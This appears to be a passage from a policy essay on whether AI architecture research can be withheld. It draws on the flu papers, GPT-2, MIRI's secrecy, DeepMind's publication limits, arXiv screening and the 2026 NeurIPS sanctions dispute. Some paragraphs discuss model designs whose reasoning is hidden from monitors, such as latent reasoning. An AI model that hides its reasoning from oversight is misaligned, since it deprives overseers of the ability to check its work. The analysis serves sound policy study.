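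By then it was too late to keep the idea secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two groups had reached similar results by different methods. In 2013, a group in Harbin reported that hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus could spread between guinea pigs.

Redaction would work even less well for a new architecture. The board could at least separate the finding that such a virus is possible from the instructions for making it. But an engineer who learns only that running a transformer's middle layers repeatedly improves its reasoning already has most of the instructions. The missing details would still have some value, since Geiping and colleagues failed twice before they trained Huginn successfully, but another group could also work them out by trial and error.

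### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During those months, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text.

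OpenAI withheld its largest model for nine months but published the architecture. Its paper describes the differences from the previous model in a few sentences, and other researchers needed little more to build their own version. In August 2019, six months into that period, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a close substitute. Their model was the same size, and they had trained it on a similar collection of text with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

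When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, since people could already use the Brown model for the same purposes, but the delay may have helped. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making the model harder for academics to study. Its defenders thought companies needed to practise holding models back before they built a dangerous one.

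OpenAI later became more secretive about architecture. Its 2020 GPT-3 paper gives the number of layers and the length of the internal vectors, although the company sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. Its March 2023 GPT-4 report leaves out the architecture, the number of weights and the training compute. The company cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered.

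### When publishing helps the defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe work out when publishing a result does more good than harm. They compare how much it helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who would protect against misuse. In their analysis, the help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. The help to defenders also depends on whether a solution exists, how much effort will go into finding it, and how hard it will be to spread.

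Computer security researchers often publish the flaws they find, because a software company can usually write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying this practice. Many harmful uses of AI, such as deceiving the public with fake videos, exploit weaknesses in people or institutions, which are much harder to fix than software flaws.

Their questions suggest a much stronger case for withholding papers on designs that save training compute than on designs that hide reasoning. A design that saves compute helps people who have few chips, and regulators can do little in response except lower their compute thresholds. A design that hides reasoning gives a criminal no new ability, and the people who build monitors need to know how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, could calculate how much unwritten reasoning Coconut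 allows because Meta's researchers had published the method.

But publication can also lead other companies to adopt an opaque design. Those companies mean no harm, so Shevlane and Dafoe's division into attackers and defenders doesn't capture this downside well. Someone who cares mainly about keeping a norm of readable reasoning might still prefer such papers to stay unpublished.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

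MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, has tried secrecy itself. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to help safety.

Soares worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. Checking each idea takes time, and a researcher who expects to publish may avoid a promising line of thought because it looks risky.

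In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research had made limited progress and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed to this, or whether the withheld ideas would have been dangerous. The research was difficult and might have failed anyway, but researchers elsewhere might have found mistakes sooner if MIRI had published its work. They also could not learn from MIRI's failed attempts, so some may have repeated them.

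### Commercial secrecy

AI companies now withhold research mainly to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

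DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All four accounts rely on the same newspaper report and its anonymous sources, but the general trend is visible in what companies publish about their models. For example, Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer but does not give its size.

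A safety reviewer would withhold a dangerous design but publish evidence of a model's weaknesses, while a company protecting its business has reasons to withhold both. Governments that want to keep efficient architectures from spreading might welcome this commercial secrecy, but they would also lose information they need to assess the models on sale.

Withholding a method does not always keep it secret for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but described the training only in outline. Four months later, DeepSeek published a detailed method with similar results. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent. A company has to let people use its model to make money from it, and the model's outputs can help competitors reproduce a secret method.

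Above all, a company can still use a design it keeps secret. If Google withheld a paper on a new kind of attention for six months, it could build the design into Gemini on the first day and gain a head start over everyone else. The inventor often has more chips than anyone who would read the paper, so the most dangerous model may be its own rather than a small group's copy. Astra's reasoning, for example, was no easier to read before its design leaked than afterward.

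Secrecy also denies outside scientists the evidence they need to judge a design. In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, without the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest because they could neither check the results properly nor build on them. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. By then, other companies had built similar systems from the published description, so withholding the code had hindered independent checks more than it had prevented copying.

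Outsiders have no description of a secret architecture to work from, so they have to trust the company's own tests. The company could show the design confidentially to a few evaluators, as some proposals for public reporting would allow. That is much better than nothing, but a few evaluators with limited time are likely to miss problems that a whole research field would find.

### Why papers are hard to stop

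*Science* and *Nature* could hold back the full flu papers because few people outside the two research groups had copies. Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server, before any reviewer approves them. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is a genuine scientific paper on a suitable subject, but they do not review its results. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper there about six months before they presented it at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. If the conference had rejected it, other researchers would still have had the design.

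Preprint servers are therefore a better place to stop a paper than conferences. bioRxiv, the preprint server for biology, already screens submissions for risks to health and biosecurity. arXiv tightened its own rules in October 2025, when it stopped accepting most computer science reviews and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It could refuse papers on latent reasoning too, but researchers could post them on their own websites within minutes.

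The number of papers makes screening harder. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about three years to screen the 2025 submissions. A small team could do that, but 15 minutes would hardly be enough to recognise an architecture as important as the transformer, which was introduced in a paper about translation. Ordinary reviewers already miss more obvious problems. An analysis cited by The Transmitter found that many papers accepted in 2025 contained references that AI had made up.

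Withdrawing a paper after publication achieves little, because readers will have copied the code. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Code for a new architecture is even easier to spread than those files, which took up many gigabytes. It may be only a few hundred lines long, and a competent programmer can often rewrite it from the formulas.

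Other groups may also find the same design without seeing the paper. Researchers in Amsterdam and at DeepMind independently invented the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate new examples, and posted their papers within a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14. Even an outline of a design can help a rival. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020, the company only outlined how it worked. By the following summer, a team at the University of Washington had built a system nearly as accurate, partly by following that outline.

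These examples may understate how well secrecy works, because they leave out any secret that nobody has rediscovered. A delay of six or seven months can also be worth having if somebody uses the time to prepare. But laboratories would have to withhold new designs year after year, and any one group could end the delay for everyone by publishing.

### How researchers reacted to exclusion from NeurIPS

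Conferences can exclude researchers as well as papers. NeurIPS did so by mistake in a handbook it published on 23 March 2026. Its foundation is based in California and has to obey US sanctions. The handbook explained this, but linked to a government database covering far more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reports that the rule would have barred papers from Chinese companies such as Huawei, which had previously sponsored the conference.

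Chinese organisations reacted within days, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or help run it, and threatened to remove it from its list of recommended conferences. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS and said it would not count papers accepted there in 2026 as representative work in its own evaluations.

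Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, and that others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. NeurIPS apologised on 27 March and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations on a narrower sanctions list and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them.

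The apology did not end the dispute. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers, for fear of harming their careers. CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers. Along with other national bodies, it had asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how they could become more competitive. But the split was not complete. The December programme included an invited talk in Sydney by Tie-Yan Liu, the head of a research institute in Beijing. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, describes him as the first scholar working at a mainland Chinese university or institute to receive such an invitation.

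The dispute is imperfect evidence of how researchers would react to a safety rule. NeurIPS had excluded people because of where they worked, on the authority of one government, and many researchers would have found this unfair regardless of what the excluded papers contained. They might accept a rule that applied to everyone and covered only a few dangerous designs. But they would probably want to know who had written it, and they would be about as suspicious of a rule from the US government.

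A conference also needs researchers from both China and the United States. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports on a study by Carnegie China, a research centre, that followed 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Three-quarters of them now work in China or the United States, with China six percentage points ahead. At ICLR, another leading conference, authors in mainland China accounted for 43.7% of the papers accepted in 2026, against 31.9% for the United States, according to *AI研究格局巨變* from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. If NeurIPS refused papers on new architectures and Chinese conferences did not, many of those papers would appear in China instead. American researchers could still read them online, but would have less say in how they were reviewed.

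CAST's response also suggests a way to discourage publication without controlling preprints. It made a NeurIPS paper less useful to a scientist's career without forbidding anyone to submit one, and some researchers reportedly stayed away as a result. Universities and funders could similarly refuse to count papers on a restricted kind of architecture towards jobs and grants. This would put pressure on academics but have little effect on researchers at AI companies, whose employers already pay them for designs they never publish.
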